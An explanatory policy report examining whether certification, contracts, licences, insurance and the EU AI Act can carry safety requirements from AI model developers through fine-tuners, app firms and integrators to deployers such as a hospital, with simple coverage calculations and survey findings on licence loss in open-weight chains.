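# Can certification carry safety requirements through AI model supply chains?

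## What is an AI model supply chain, and what does a certificate say?

An AI model supply chain is the series of organisations between the firm that trains a model and the people who use it. Building an advanced model takes a lot of data and computing power, and staff who are hard to hire, so most organisations that use AI buy access to a model somebody else trained, or download one, and adapt it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) mentions exam-proctoring software that repackages Amazon's facial recognition service and that universities buy from a vendor. A student whom the software fails to recognise could have a complaint against the university, the vendor or Amazon, and may not know that Amazon is involved.

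Certification is one of the older ways to give buyers confidence in suppliers they cannot inspect in person. An outside body examines a firm, process or product against a written standard and issues a certificate if it passes. A tiered scheme has several levels of strictness, so a supplier of low-risk goods faces a lighter check than a maker of weapons parts. The British government and the Pentagon both use such schemes to improve their suppliers' cybersecurity. Whether certificates could also carry safety requirements along a chain of AI firms depends first on who those firms are and how much they know about one another.

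### The firms in the chain

"Upstream" means towards the firm that trained the model, and "downstream" means towards the final user. The model developer is furthest upstream. It trains the model, which sets the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model responds. It also builds in any safeguards the model starts with and chooses how to release the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an API, a channel over which other firms' software sends requests and receives answers, or it can publish an open-weight version, whose weights anyone can download.

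A cloud host runs models on its servers for other firms. A model hub is a site from which people download models, and the largest is Hugging Face. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further on new data, which changes its weights. An API wrapper builds a product that sends requests to a model hosted by someone else. It adds an interface, tools and a system prompt (standing instructions sent with every request) but does not change the weights. An integrator builds the model or product into a customer's larger system, and so decides which records it can read and what actions it can trigger. The deployer is the organisation that uses the finished system in its own work.

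*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides the chain in much the same way and notes that one large company may hold several of these roles at once. Terms vary, though. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the firm that adapts a model and "user" for the bank or hospital that uses it.

In a hypothetical supply chain, a developer sells a general-purpose model through an API and also releases an open-weight version. A fine-tuner downloads the open version, trains it further to write clinical notes, and runs the result on rented cloud servers. An eight-person firm uses that model in an app that turns a doctor's dictation into a draft note. An integrator installs the app in a hospital and connects it to the patient records.

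Any of these organisations can make the product less safe without being reckless and without the others noticing. Suppose the developer trained its model to flag uncertain doses. The fine-tuner's training may undo this as a side effect. The app firm, whose customers want tidy notes, may instruct the model to leave out caveats. The integrator may let drafts go straight into the record, although the developer assumed in its documentation that a doctor would read each one first. The hospital may start using the app, which was meant for ward notes, to write discharge letters.

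*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how firms that modify a model can raise its risks by improving its capabilities or compromising its safety features. Either can happen by accident. For instance, a developer might train a model to refuse requests for help acquiring chemical weapons, and a later firm could override that training. Williams and colleagues conclude that rules which bind only the original developer can therefore fail.

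### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm cannot see who else is in its chain. A firm generally knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those organisations deal with, but it may know nothing about any beyond that. How far it can see depends on the firm and the chain.

In the invented case, the hospital knows the integrator and has probably heard of the app firm. It may not know that there is a fine-tuner, or which developer's model the app is built on. The developer does not know that the hospital exists, because someone just downloaded its model as a file. If the app firm had bought access through the developer's API instead, the developer would have had an account name and a stream of requests, but it still would not have known that the requests came from a hospital ward. Cobbe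 and colleagues found that AI services typically make few if any checks on who their customers are or what they intend to do.

| Organisation | What it can change | What it can usually see | What usually lies out of its sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, built-in safeguards, form of release | Training data, its own test results | Who adapted the open version, and for what |
| Cloud host or model hub | Availability and terms of access | Accounts, traffic or download counts | The purpose of the finished product |
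| Fine-tuner | Weights, and with them the safeguards | Its own data and tests, the developer's published documents | Most of the original training; the hospital |
| App firm (API wrapper) | System prompt, interface, tools | Its own instructions, the answers that come back | The weights, and any instructions the fine-tuner adds |
| Integrator | Connections to records, permissions | The hospital's systems, the app's manual | How anyone trained or tested the model |
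| Hospital (deployer) | Who uses the app, for what, with what checks | Daily use, and the errors its doctors catch | Failures that firms upstream already know about |

An organisation can also know which firms are in its chain without knowing what each one did. *Position is Power* (2025), a paper on bias in system prompts, notes that each organisation in a chain can add a prompt that significantly alters the model's behaviour, but sees only its own contribution. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why the organisation at the end of the chain may not hear of a risk. Firms upstream may not disclose it, most likely for commercial confidentiality, or may not know they have created it. The risk may also come from the interaction of parts that different firms supplied, and so appear only when the system is in use.

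That last possibility is a problem for any scheme that examines firms one at a time. Cobbe and colleagues warn that statistical guarantees for separate components may not hold once someone combines them, and that different firms may have tested their components against different threats. Certifying every component would therefore not certify the whole chain. Providers also update their models regularly, and a customer may lack the information and staff to reassess the product each time.

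Cobbe and colleagues are pessimistic about how much documentation can help with this. They argue that in many cases no single firm knows enough about both how a system is made and how it is used to assess the risks reliably, and that documents about one stage of a system's life do little to reveal the connections between firms. Teichmann has more confidence in documents. He describes a process in which the integrator draws on the developer's model card, a summary of what a model is for, how it performs and where it fails, to write its own documentation, and the deployer then follows the integrator's instructions. But Teichmann grants that this process depends on the quality and completeness of the upstream documents, which researchers can measure.

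### The shape of real chains

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest map of the firms involved. Starting from 36 large model providers, the researchers ran monthly web searches for deals and partnerships. They used a language model to extract the relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company posts dated between November 2022 and October 2026. After filtering, the map includes 4,520 organisations. Among companies with established ties to other companies, the best-connected 10% account for about 80% of the relationships and about 85% of those that concern models. Concentration dipped during 2023 and has risen since, even as the number of firms has grown.

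These are shares of publicly reported relationships, not shares of the market. A search that starts from 36 large firms will also tend to find them at the centre and pick up few eight-person app makers. Cen and colleagues nevertheless expect that weighting the firms by revenue would show more concentration, so the general picture is probably right. Their map does not measure how long chains usually are, but it includes some with several steps. In one, ByteDance gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service.

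Supply chain depth is easier to study among open-weight models, because Hugging Face lets people record which model they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models there. One tree begins with a language model from IBM and contains 147 models across five generations. IBM's model has eighteen direct descendants, only two of which have descendants of their own. Many trees are broad and shallow in this way, though some models sit nearly 40 generations down. Each generation is a modified model, but not necessarily the work of a new firm, since one person can produce several in an afternoon. The trees also omit any link that nobody recorded, and they stop at Hugging Face, so they don't include the wrapper, the integrator or the hospital.

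The same data can be used to test Teichmann's pipeline, and the results are discouraging. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivative models have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. Licences also tend to become less restrictive from parent to child, sometimes in violation of the upstream terms. Length is a crude measure of documentation, since a short card can refer back to the parent's, but a buyer further down the supply chain would want more information about what changed, and automatically generated text is unlikely to provide it.

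Many of those in the middle are not ordinary firms. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face download records for 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models, for example by storing the weights at lower precision so they fit on smaller machines, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Models from companies fell from about 69% of downloads up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, while models from unaffiliated individuals rose from about 17% to 39%. An auditor certifying one of those individuals might find no staff, written procedures or legal name.

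By contrast, the open-weight chain has become narrow at the top. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and found that Qwen, a family released by the Chinese company Alibaba, was the base for 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. It also cautions that a large private deployment can appear as one download. In the invented case, the fine-tuner could download the model once and the hospital's doctors could then use it for every note they write. A scheme could therefore list the main developers and hosts without much trouble, but it would have to reach the firms near the user without a register of them.

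### Who issues a certificate, and for what

Certification involves several organisations. The scheme owner, which may be a government department or an industry body, sets the requirements and the rules for checking them. A certification body checks whether applicants meet the requirements and issues the certificate, normally for a fee that the applicant pays. An accreditation body, which in Britain is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, checks that certification bodies are competent and impartial. Some schemes have no accreditation, and the scheme owner approves the certification bodies itself. The certificate lists the certified firm and the scope, which is the part of the firm and the products or systems that the certificate covers. If the eight-person firm's certificate covered its office network but not the app, it would be of little use to the hospital.

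Buyers often use "certified" for statements that rest on different amounts of checking. In a self-declaration, a firm itself states that it meets a standard. This costs little, and its worth depends on the firm's honesty and on what happens to firms that lie. Certification proper requires a third party to judge whether the firm meets the standard. An attestation report, of which the American SOC 2 report is the best known, is an accountant's opinion on a firm's description of its own controls. It is not strictly a certificate, and a customer has to read it to find out what the accountant tested and what problems they found. (Standards bodies use "attestation" more widely, for any formal statement that something meets its requirements, whoever makes it.) A tiered scheme can combine these methods, with self-declaration at the lowest level and an outside audit higher up.

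The other distinction is between certificates for organisations and certificates for products. A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, concerns how an organisation runs its processes, including whether it assigns responsibility, assesses risks and acts on what it finds. A product certificate concerns the product itself. The fine-tuner could run its processes well, hold a valid and accurate management-system certificate, and still release a model that invents drug doses.

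A product certificate comes closer to what the hospital wants to know, but it goes out of date faster. The British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, citing experience in cybersecurity, warned in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that a constantly changing product is difficult to certify, and that more detailed certifications generally hold for a shorter time. If the fine-tuner retrains its model every month, a certificate for one version will soon no longer cover the model in use.

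### Buyers push upstream

Firms rarely seek certification for its own sake. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit observes that some do so out of principle or to stand out from competitors, that the middle of the market responds better to appeals to self-interest, and that the least engaged firms may need top-down rules. A customer who will not sign without a certificate gives a firm a strong self-interested reason to get one. This pressure passes upstream from customer to supplier. The hospital asks the integrator for a certificate, the integrator asks the app firm, and the app firm asks the fine-tuner.

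That direction is mostly right for ordinary cybersecurity, because buyers worry that a supplier's weakness will become their own. AI models add the danger that a sound product becomes less safe as later firms alter it. To address this, the developer's conditions of safe use would have to bind the fine-tuner, the app firm, the integrator and the hospital. Contracts, licences and legal duties can carry these conditions down the chain, but the usual commercial reason to get a certificate is to satisfy customers, not suppliers. A fine-tuner that downloaded a model for free gains no sale by proving its good conduct to the developer. The hospital, at the end of the chain, has no business customer to ask it for a certificate.

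The upstream pressure also weakens as it approaches the developer, because a provider with many customers depends very little on any one of them and, as Cobbe and colleagues note, typically offers its contracts on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. An eight-person firm has too little leverage to demand an audit of a leading AI laboratory. On the open-weight branch, the fine-tuner may not even have a supplier to ask.

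Still, the two directions overlap in the middle of the chain. The fine-tuner and the app firm are downstream of the developer but upstream of the hospital, so the hospital's demands can reach them if each buyer passes those demands on. Deciding what the hospital should demand is harder. As Reed and colleagues describe it, the developer knows the model's limitations and failures but does not know how others will use it, while the organisation that uses it knows the setting but may not know about the failures. The hospital has the money to insist on a certificate, but the developer has much of the knowledge needed to make it useful.

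## How does a certification requirement pass from one firm to the next?

A firm usually gets certified because someone with power over it has asked for a certificate. A customer can withhold a contract, a model developer can withhold access, an insurer can refuse cover, and a regulator can fine the firm or keep its product off the market. These four parties give five routes along the chain, because a customer can ask only its own supplier for a certificate or also require that supplier to ask the next one.

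### The five routes

The simplest way is for a buyer to demand a certificate. The hospital in the invented chain tells the integrator that it will not sign without one. It can enforce this without a regulator by taking its business elsewhere. But the demand covers only the firm the hospital deals with. The integrator may then ask the app firm for a certificate, or it may decide that its own was all the hospital wanted.

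A flow-down clause is meant to remove that choice. The hospital's contract requires the integrator to put the same requirement, including the clause itself, into its contract with the app firm, which must then do the same with the fine-tuner. The Pentagon's CMMC scheme passes cybersecurity requirements to subcontractors this way. Each firm enforces the clause against the next one. The hospital normally has no contract with the app firm, so it can enforce the clause only against the integrator, and only if it finds out that the integrator broke it. The clause also stops wherever there is no negotiated contract, for example where a developer sells on standard terms or a fine-tuner downloads a model for free.

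A supplier's conditions of access pass requirements in the other direction, from the developer towards the user. The developer uses its API terms, or the licence on an open-weight model, to set out what its customers may do and what they must require of their own customers. It can enforce API terms by closing an account, but it generally has to go to court to enforce a licence on a downloaded model.

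An insurer could require a certificate before covering the app firm against claims over faulty notes, or it could charge certified firms less. It would enforce the condition by refusing cover or disputing a claim. Insurance could extend the requirement to a small firm that no large customer has approached, but the requirement would not pass beyond the policyholder, and it would not apply to uninsured firms. An insurer would also want evidence that certified firms cause fewer losses, and for new AI products that would probably take years of claims to collect.

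A legal duty depends less on bargaining power than a supplier contract or a customer's demand does, because a regulator enforces it. It can bind a fine-tuner that has no supplier contract and no customer asking for certification. It applies only within the regulator's jurisdiction and only to firms that the law says must comply. In practice it may reach fewer firms, because the regulator has to find them.

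Williams and colleagues compare several ways to use the law to manage risks from modified models. A government could regulate the firms that modify models, for instance by requiring them to test modified models for new dangerous capabilities. It could instead require the original developer to limit what others can modify, or add no new rules and only clarify how existing liability law applies. Williams and colleagues favour voluntary guidance and rules for the original developer, with targeted duties for the firms that modify models if those firms can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. They are wary of starting with those duties because the firms are numerous and varied, and because regulation can burden small firms disproportionately. A law that made developers responsible for later modifications would give them a reason to put conditions on access, so a legal duty can strengthen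 contractual requirements.

### How far a requirement gets

A simple model shows how quickly a requirement can fade. Suppose each firm passes it on with probability *p*, independently of the others, and every firm that receives it gets a certificate. The requirement then reaches a firm *n* handovers away with probability *p*ⁿ. Some certificates will be unsound, perhaps because the auditor missed a problem or because the scope leaves out the product. If *q* is the share of certificates that are sound, the share of firms at that distance with a sound certificate is:

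coverage = *p*ⁿ × *q*

In the invented chain, the hospital's demand passes through the integrator and the app firm, so the fine-tuner is three handovers away. With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.8, coverage is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 17%. Roughly five in six fine-tuners in such chains would have no sound certificate, even though most firms that received the requirement passed it on. These values are illustrations, not estimates. In the table, *q* stays at 0.8 and the other values vary.

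| Chance that each firm passes the requirement on | 1 handover | 2 handovers | 3 handovers | 4 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 29% | 17% | 10% |
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 41% | 33% |
| 95% | 76% | 72% | 69% | 65% |

In a long chain with a low *p*, better audits don't help much. Perfect certificates would raise coverage from 17% to only 22%, while raising *p* to 0.8 with the same audits would raise it to 41%. In a short chain where nearly every firm passes the requirement on, audit quality becomes the main limit, since coverage can never exceed *q*.

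A hub that contracts directly with every downstream firm brings *n* down to 1. With the original values of *p* and *q*, this raises coverage to 48%, nearly three times as high. The British wealth manager St James's Place acted as a hub when it required Cyber Essentials of the firms in its network, and a model host could do something similar for the firms that use it. The concentration that Cen and colleagues found suggests that a few AI companies are well placed to act as hubs. A hub would probably also have a higher *p*, because one legal department can write one contract and check everyone against it. A developer that sells API access is only a partial hub, because it has a contract with the app firm but usually not with the integrator or the hospital.

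The independence assumption is the weakest part of the model, and when it fails, coverage can be higher or lower than the model predicts. Firms in the same chain often work in the same sector and follow the same habits. Suppose half of all chains are in strict sectors where *p* is 0.9, and half are in lax ones where it is 0.3. The average *p* is still 0.6, but coverage after three handovers is 30%, averaging 58% in the strict sectors and 2% in the lax ones. Overall coverage is higher, but almost all of it is in sectors where firms were already careful. Leverage may also fall along the chain. If the three handovers have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is again 0.6, but coverage drops to 13%.

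Real supply chains are networks, so the same requirement can reach a firm through several customers. A fine-tuner at the end of ten separate chains like the hospital's would receive it through at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − 0.216)¹⁰, or about 91%, and one certificate might satisfy all its customers. This makes popular suppliers easier to certify. The calculation doesn't hold if all ten chains run through the same integrator, because that integrator's decision applies to all of them. Similarly, if a hub drops the requirement or accepts worthless certificates, coverage fails for all the firms connected to it.

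The values of *p* and *q* are also not independent. A buyer who demands certificates from everybody without reading them raises *p* but probably lowers *q*, because suppliers can then look for the easiest certificate to get.

### When a firm decides to certify

A firm can also refuse to get certified. Certification makes commercial sense when the profit from contracts the firm would win or keep as a result exceeds the cost, including staff time and any changes needed to pass.

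Suppose, using invented figures, that a certificate would cost the eight-person app firm £10,000 a year, and a hospital contract would bring in £15,000 a year in profit. The firm has an even chance of winning the contract if it is certified and no chance otherwise. If only one hospital asks, the certificate is worth £7,500 a year on average, which is less than it costs, so the firm should not get it. If two such hospitals ask, the certificate is worth £15,000 and the firm should get it. A third hospital would then find a certified supplier without having asked for one. Adoption can therefore be slow while few buyers ask for certification and speed up once enough of them do.

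The same calculation shows why a developer would struggle to make certification a condition of access. The app firm would compare £10,000 a year with the cost of switching to another model. If a free open-weight model worked nearly as well, the firm would switch and the developer would lose a customer. The hospital risks less by requiring a certificate because it is the buyer. A developer could insist on certification more easily if its competitors did the same or the law required all of them to.

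### How ISO 9000 spread

Buyers' demands have spread a certification widely before. ISO 9000 is a family of management-system standards for quality, and by December 2003 more than 560,000 sites in 152 countries had certificates. In *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, Corbett (2006) tested a popular explanation for this spread. The explanation is that European firms were the first to certify in large numbers and then required their suppliers, including those abroad, to certify too, and that after exporters brought the standard into a country, many other firms there adopted it.

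Corbett broke the explanation into four conditions that must all hold, and tested the corresponding hypotheses on survey data from more than 5,000 firms in nine countries. The results were consistent with certification having spread partly upstream, from buyers to their suppliers. The coverage model leaves out the later spread among firms that did not export to Europe. A firm may certify because its competitors have done so, even if no customer has passed the requirement on.

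The finding covers only part of the diffusion, and "consistent with" is weaker than proof. Firms that export to demanding customers may differ from other firms in ways that would have led them to certify anyway, and a survey can't easily rule this out. The number of certificates also doesn't show how many were sound, so the study is evidence about *p* but not *q*. For AI, it supports the idea that a hospital's demand could reach a fine-tuner through the firms between them, but it gives much less reason to expect a developer's safety conditions to reach the hospital.

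### What API terms pass on

Developers that sell access through an API already hold their customers responsible for people further downstream. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let a business build Claude, Anthropic's AI model, into products for its own customers, provided that the business and its users follow Anthropic's policies. The business must warn users to check factual claims independently and cooperate with reasonable requests for information about who it is and how it uses the service. If a user breaks the usage policy and a third party sues Anthropic over it, the business must defend the case, and Anthropic may suspend the business's access over a single user's actions. In May 2024, Anthropic asked customers only for "reasonable efforts" to make their users comply.

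Anthropic's *Usage Policy* includes conditions that a safety certificate might cover. If someone uses Claude to recommend a diagnosis, a treatment or a dose, a qualified person must review the recommendation before it reaches the patient as advice, and the patient must be able to see that AI produced it. An earlier Anthropic announcement, *Usage policy update*, limited such duties to consumer-facing output. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses the products for these recommendations. It took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such terms.

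The review requirement exempts internal drafting and summarising. If the app firm had built its product on Claude, the product might be exempt while it only turned dictation into draft notes. If the product began to suggest doses, the requirement would apply, and the app firm would need some way to make sure that the hospital's doctors reviewed them, even though it may never have visited the hospital.

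OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, similarly oblige API customers to ensure that their end users follow the documentation. For a feature that creates synthetic voices from written descriptions, OpenAI uses an explicit flow-down clause. The customer must disclose that the speech is AI-generated, must not intentionally remove OpenAI's indicators of AI origin, and must require its end users to follow the same rules. A 2025 text of OpenAI's services agreement makes customers responsible for what people do through their applications and forbids them to let end users break OpenAI's policies. Customers also have a financial incentive to comply, because OpenAI's promise to cover API customers against some intellectual-property claims lapses if the customer or its end users disabled or ignored relevant safety features.

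Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's service terms do not require a certificate for ordinary API access, nor do they require the app firm to get one from the integrator. They pass on rules of conduct and leave the customer to work out how to enforce them. Anthropic's definition of "users" includes its customers' own customers, so its policy covers both the integrator and the hospital, even if neither has signed anything with Anthropic. In practice, Anthropic can enforce the policy on them through its control of the app firm's account.

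How well Anthropic can check compliance depends partly on how it sells the model. Under its *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic does not normally have access to what customers send or receive when they use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. The exception is a category called "Covered Models", whose users agree that Anthropic may retain their data and review it for safety, even if it had otherwise promised not to keep it.

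Anthropic's verification programmes are the closest equivalent to a certification level. Organisations doing certain cybersecurity or life-sciences work can apply for access with adjusted safeguards if they meet the eligibility criteria. This avoids the problem with the £10,000 certificate, because applicants gain something by submitting to the check. A developer could ask for an outside certificate in the same way, but only from customers who want something the ordinary product does not offer.

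### Why open weights break the contractual route

A developer loses most of these powers once somebody downloads its model, and it cannot recall the copies. Its remaining control is the licence. Some licences written for AI models prohibit uses such as surveillance, and they commonly require anyone who builds on the model to include the original terms. Most open models have no such terms. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) classified about 605,000 licence labels on models. Almost 63% were permissive, meaning they allow nearly any use and mainly require credit to the author, while 19% were licences written for AI models.

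The researchers traced these licences into finished software. They collected metadata on 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models from Hugging Face, then searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". They analysed the code to check that each project ran a model and did not just mention it in a comment. This left 136,375 projects that used 6,999 models.

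Under the researchers' rules, 35.5% of the links from a model to an application violated the model's licence. That figure includes links from permissively licensed models, whose terms are easy to meet. For models with AI-specific licences, only 0.4% of the links led to an application with the same type of licence. In almost every case, the application's stated licence omitted the model's restrictions, and it was usually a permissive one.

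The 35.5% depends heavily on what counts as a violation. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the European Commission's licence-compatibility matrix instead, they got 3.2%, because that matrix does not capture the terms of AI-specific licences. Adding those terms was reasonable, but it may overstate the number of legal breaches, because code on GitHub often contains only a model's name and fetches the file from Hugging Face when it runs. A programmer who publishes such code under a permissive licence has arguably licensed only the code. Even so, a firm that adopts the application would see no sign that the model it uses came with restrictions.

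The same research group has since found a similar pattern in a different sample. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the Label*, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Where every item in the chain had a recognisable licence, AI-specific licences carried over from model to application 4.2% of the time. Of the 321 licensed applications that used StarCoder, a code-writing model with an AI-specific licence, 314 had dropped the label.

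Copyleft licences, which require derived software to stay open on the same terms, survived that step 39% of the time. Programmers have known about copyleft for decades and have tools that warn them about it, both of which may raise *p* a good deal. Some of the difference could be coincidence, since an application's author may have chosen copyleft without looking at the model's licence.

The burden of compliance cannot explain most of these failures. Permissive licences require little more than keeping a copyright notice and the licence text. Yet *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model came with the complete notice, only 5.75% of applications preserved it. Of the permissively licensed applications, 74.2% had their own licence text and notice in order, so the programmers were not careless about licences in general. Copying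 somebody else's notice takes a minute, but nobody checks whether it was done, and nobody loses a contract for omitting it.

GitHub projects are an imperfect stand-in for commercial suppliers. Many are hobby or research projects, and a firm selling to hospitals would presumably take more care. The 2026 samples also leave out most models, because most do not declare their training data. A licence label is not a certificate either, so 4.2% is not a valid estimate of *p* for the coverage model. These studies measure how often a condition survives when it is passed on as text attached to a file. Projects that use commercial APIs treat labels much the same way (81.5% had permissive licences in a preliminary count by Jewitt and colleagues), but the model's developer can still close their accounts.

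Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders who need compliance to back up the licence with contracts or gated access, where people must ask before they can download. With gated access, the developer would know who downloaded the model from it and have their agreement to the conditions. This would not cover a fine-tuner's modified copy unless the fine-tuner gated that copy too, and a fine-tuner who disliked the conditions could start from an ungated model instead. If that fine-tuner also has no customer asking for a certificate, a legal duty may be the only remaining way to impose the requirement.

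## What does the EU AI Act already require along the chain?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes legal duties on several firms in an AI supply chain, with separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model at the start of the invented chain, can do a wide range of tasks. An AI system, such as the note-taking app, is a product built on a model. Duties for models depend mainly on how much computing power went into training, while duties for systems depend on the system's purpose. A firm in the middle of the chain can fall under both sets of rules, one or neither.

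Under the Act, a "provider" is a firm that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The firm can be based anywhere.

### What model developers owe

As a rule of thumb, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. Under Article 53, the provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

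Article 53 also requires the provider to give documentation to firms that intend to build the model into their own systems. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation includes the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its technical specifications, instructions for integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. The provider must offer these documents unprompted and keep them up to date throughout the model's life.

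This duty lets a firm see one step further along the chain, but often not when the model is open-weight. A developer does not owe documents to the AI Office or to downstream firms if it releases a model free of charge under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights and usage information. In the invented chain, the fine-tuner might have only the developer's public web page to work from.

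The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate others. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and misuse.

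A provider can argue that its model does not belong in this category, but the European Commission (2025) does not accept the model's safeguards as a reason. That seems sensible, because firms further down the supply chain may remove the safeguards.

A downstream firm can also become a model's provider without training anything. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, this happens if the original developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU and the firm builds the model into a product sold there. The eight-person app firm could therefore take on a provider's duties by overlooking that exclusion in the model's licence.

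### The one-third rule

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not specify who is responsible for a general-purpose model after another firm modifies it. Under guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025, a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a change as significant if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

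For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is:

10²⁵ ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A fine-tune that used 10²¹ operations would not count, because the threshold is about 3,300 times higher.

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the guidelines include a fallback. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a firm that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ if that model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not. The lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²², is still 33 times the compute used in the example fine-tune.

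| Original model | Threshold if its compute is known | Threshold if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
| 10²⁵ operations, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ operations, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The threshold rises with the size of the original model, so firms have the most freedom to modify the largest models. Taken literally, the threshold would allow a firm to use 3 × 10²⁵ operations to modify a model trained with 10²⁶ without becoming a provider. That is three times the amount at which the Act presumes that a newly trained model has the most advanced capabilities.

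Even a firm whose modification crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and the new training data. If the original model has the most advanced capabilities, the firm must also notify the Commission. The Commission expects few modifications to cross the threshold for now.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The threshold may also change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of compute thresholds among the Commission's plans for the year.

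### When a firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system

The Act's strictest rules for systems apply to those it classifies as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product-safety law. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document the system, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate and robust.

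If the invented hospital were in the EU, an app that only turned dictation into draft notes would probably not be high-risk. If the app also suggested doses, it would probably be a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which would make it high-risk.

Under Article 25, a downstream firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on or substantially modifies an existing one, or if it changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. These tests don't depend on computing power. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include companies and regulators, describes a firm that ranks job applicants by sending their CVs and a prompt template to a general-purpose chat system through an API, which returns a shortlist. The firm changes no weights, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system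 because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A firm that only uses a model through an API can therefore have much heavier duties than one that fine-tunes it.

A modification is substantial if it was not planned for in the original assessment and either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. In another of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system to screen applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department starts using the system to assess existing employees for promotion, adds attendance and performance data, and has it analyse video recordings of candidates. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer a provider instead of a deployer.

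Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might only retrain the system on the past year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist using the vendor's own settings. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Whether any of these counts as a substantial modification depends partly on how broadly the vendor described future changes in its first assessment, so vendors have a reason to describe them broadly.

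CERRE also describes a chain that becomes riskier although no single change is substantial. One system in a hospital estimates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first vendor releases a planned update that makes its scores more accurate for elderly patients. The second system now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it on and may get worse at detecting deteriorating patients, even though each system could have passed its own assessment.

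A purpose can also change without anyone deciding to change it. HR staff might start by using a general-purpose assistant to summarise CVs and end up using it to compare candidates. It is unclear when this would make their employer a provider, and CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft guidelines cover the related case of AI agents that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose.

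### What firms must tell each other

When a downstream firm takes over as provider under Article 25, the original provider must help it comply. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July, specifies that this help includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosure of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the original provider can avoid the whole duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which presumably takes only a sentence in its standard terms.

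Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any firm that supplies a model or component for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. If the app suggested doses, the app firm would need such an agreement with the fine-tuner. This requirement is probably the closest the Act comes to a flow-down clause, though each agreement covers only one supplier and its customer.

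The exemption for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. If the app firm had downloaded the developer's open model directly, it would apparently need a written agreement with the developer, which may not know the firm exists. The amendments also made breaches of both cooperation duties punishable by fines.

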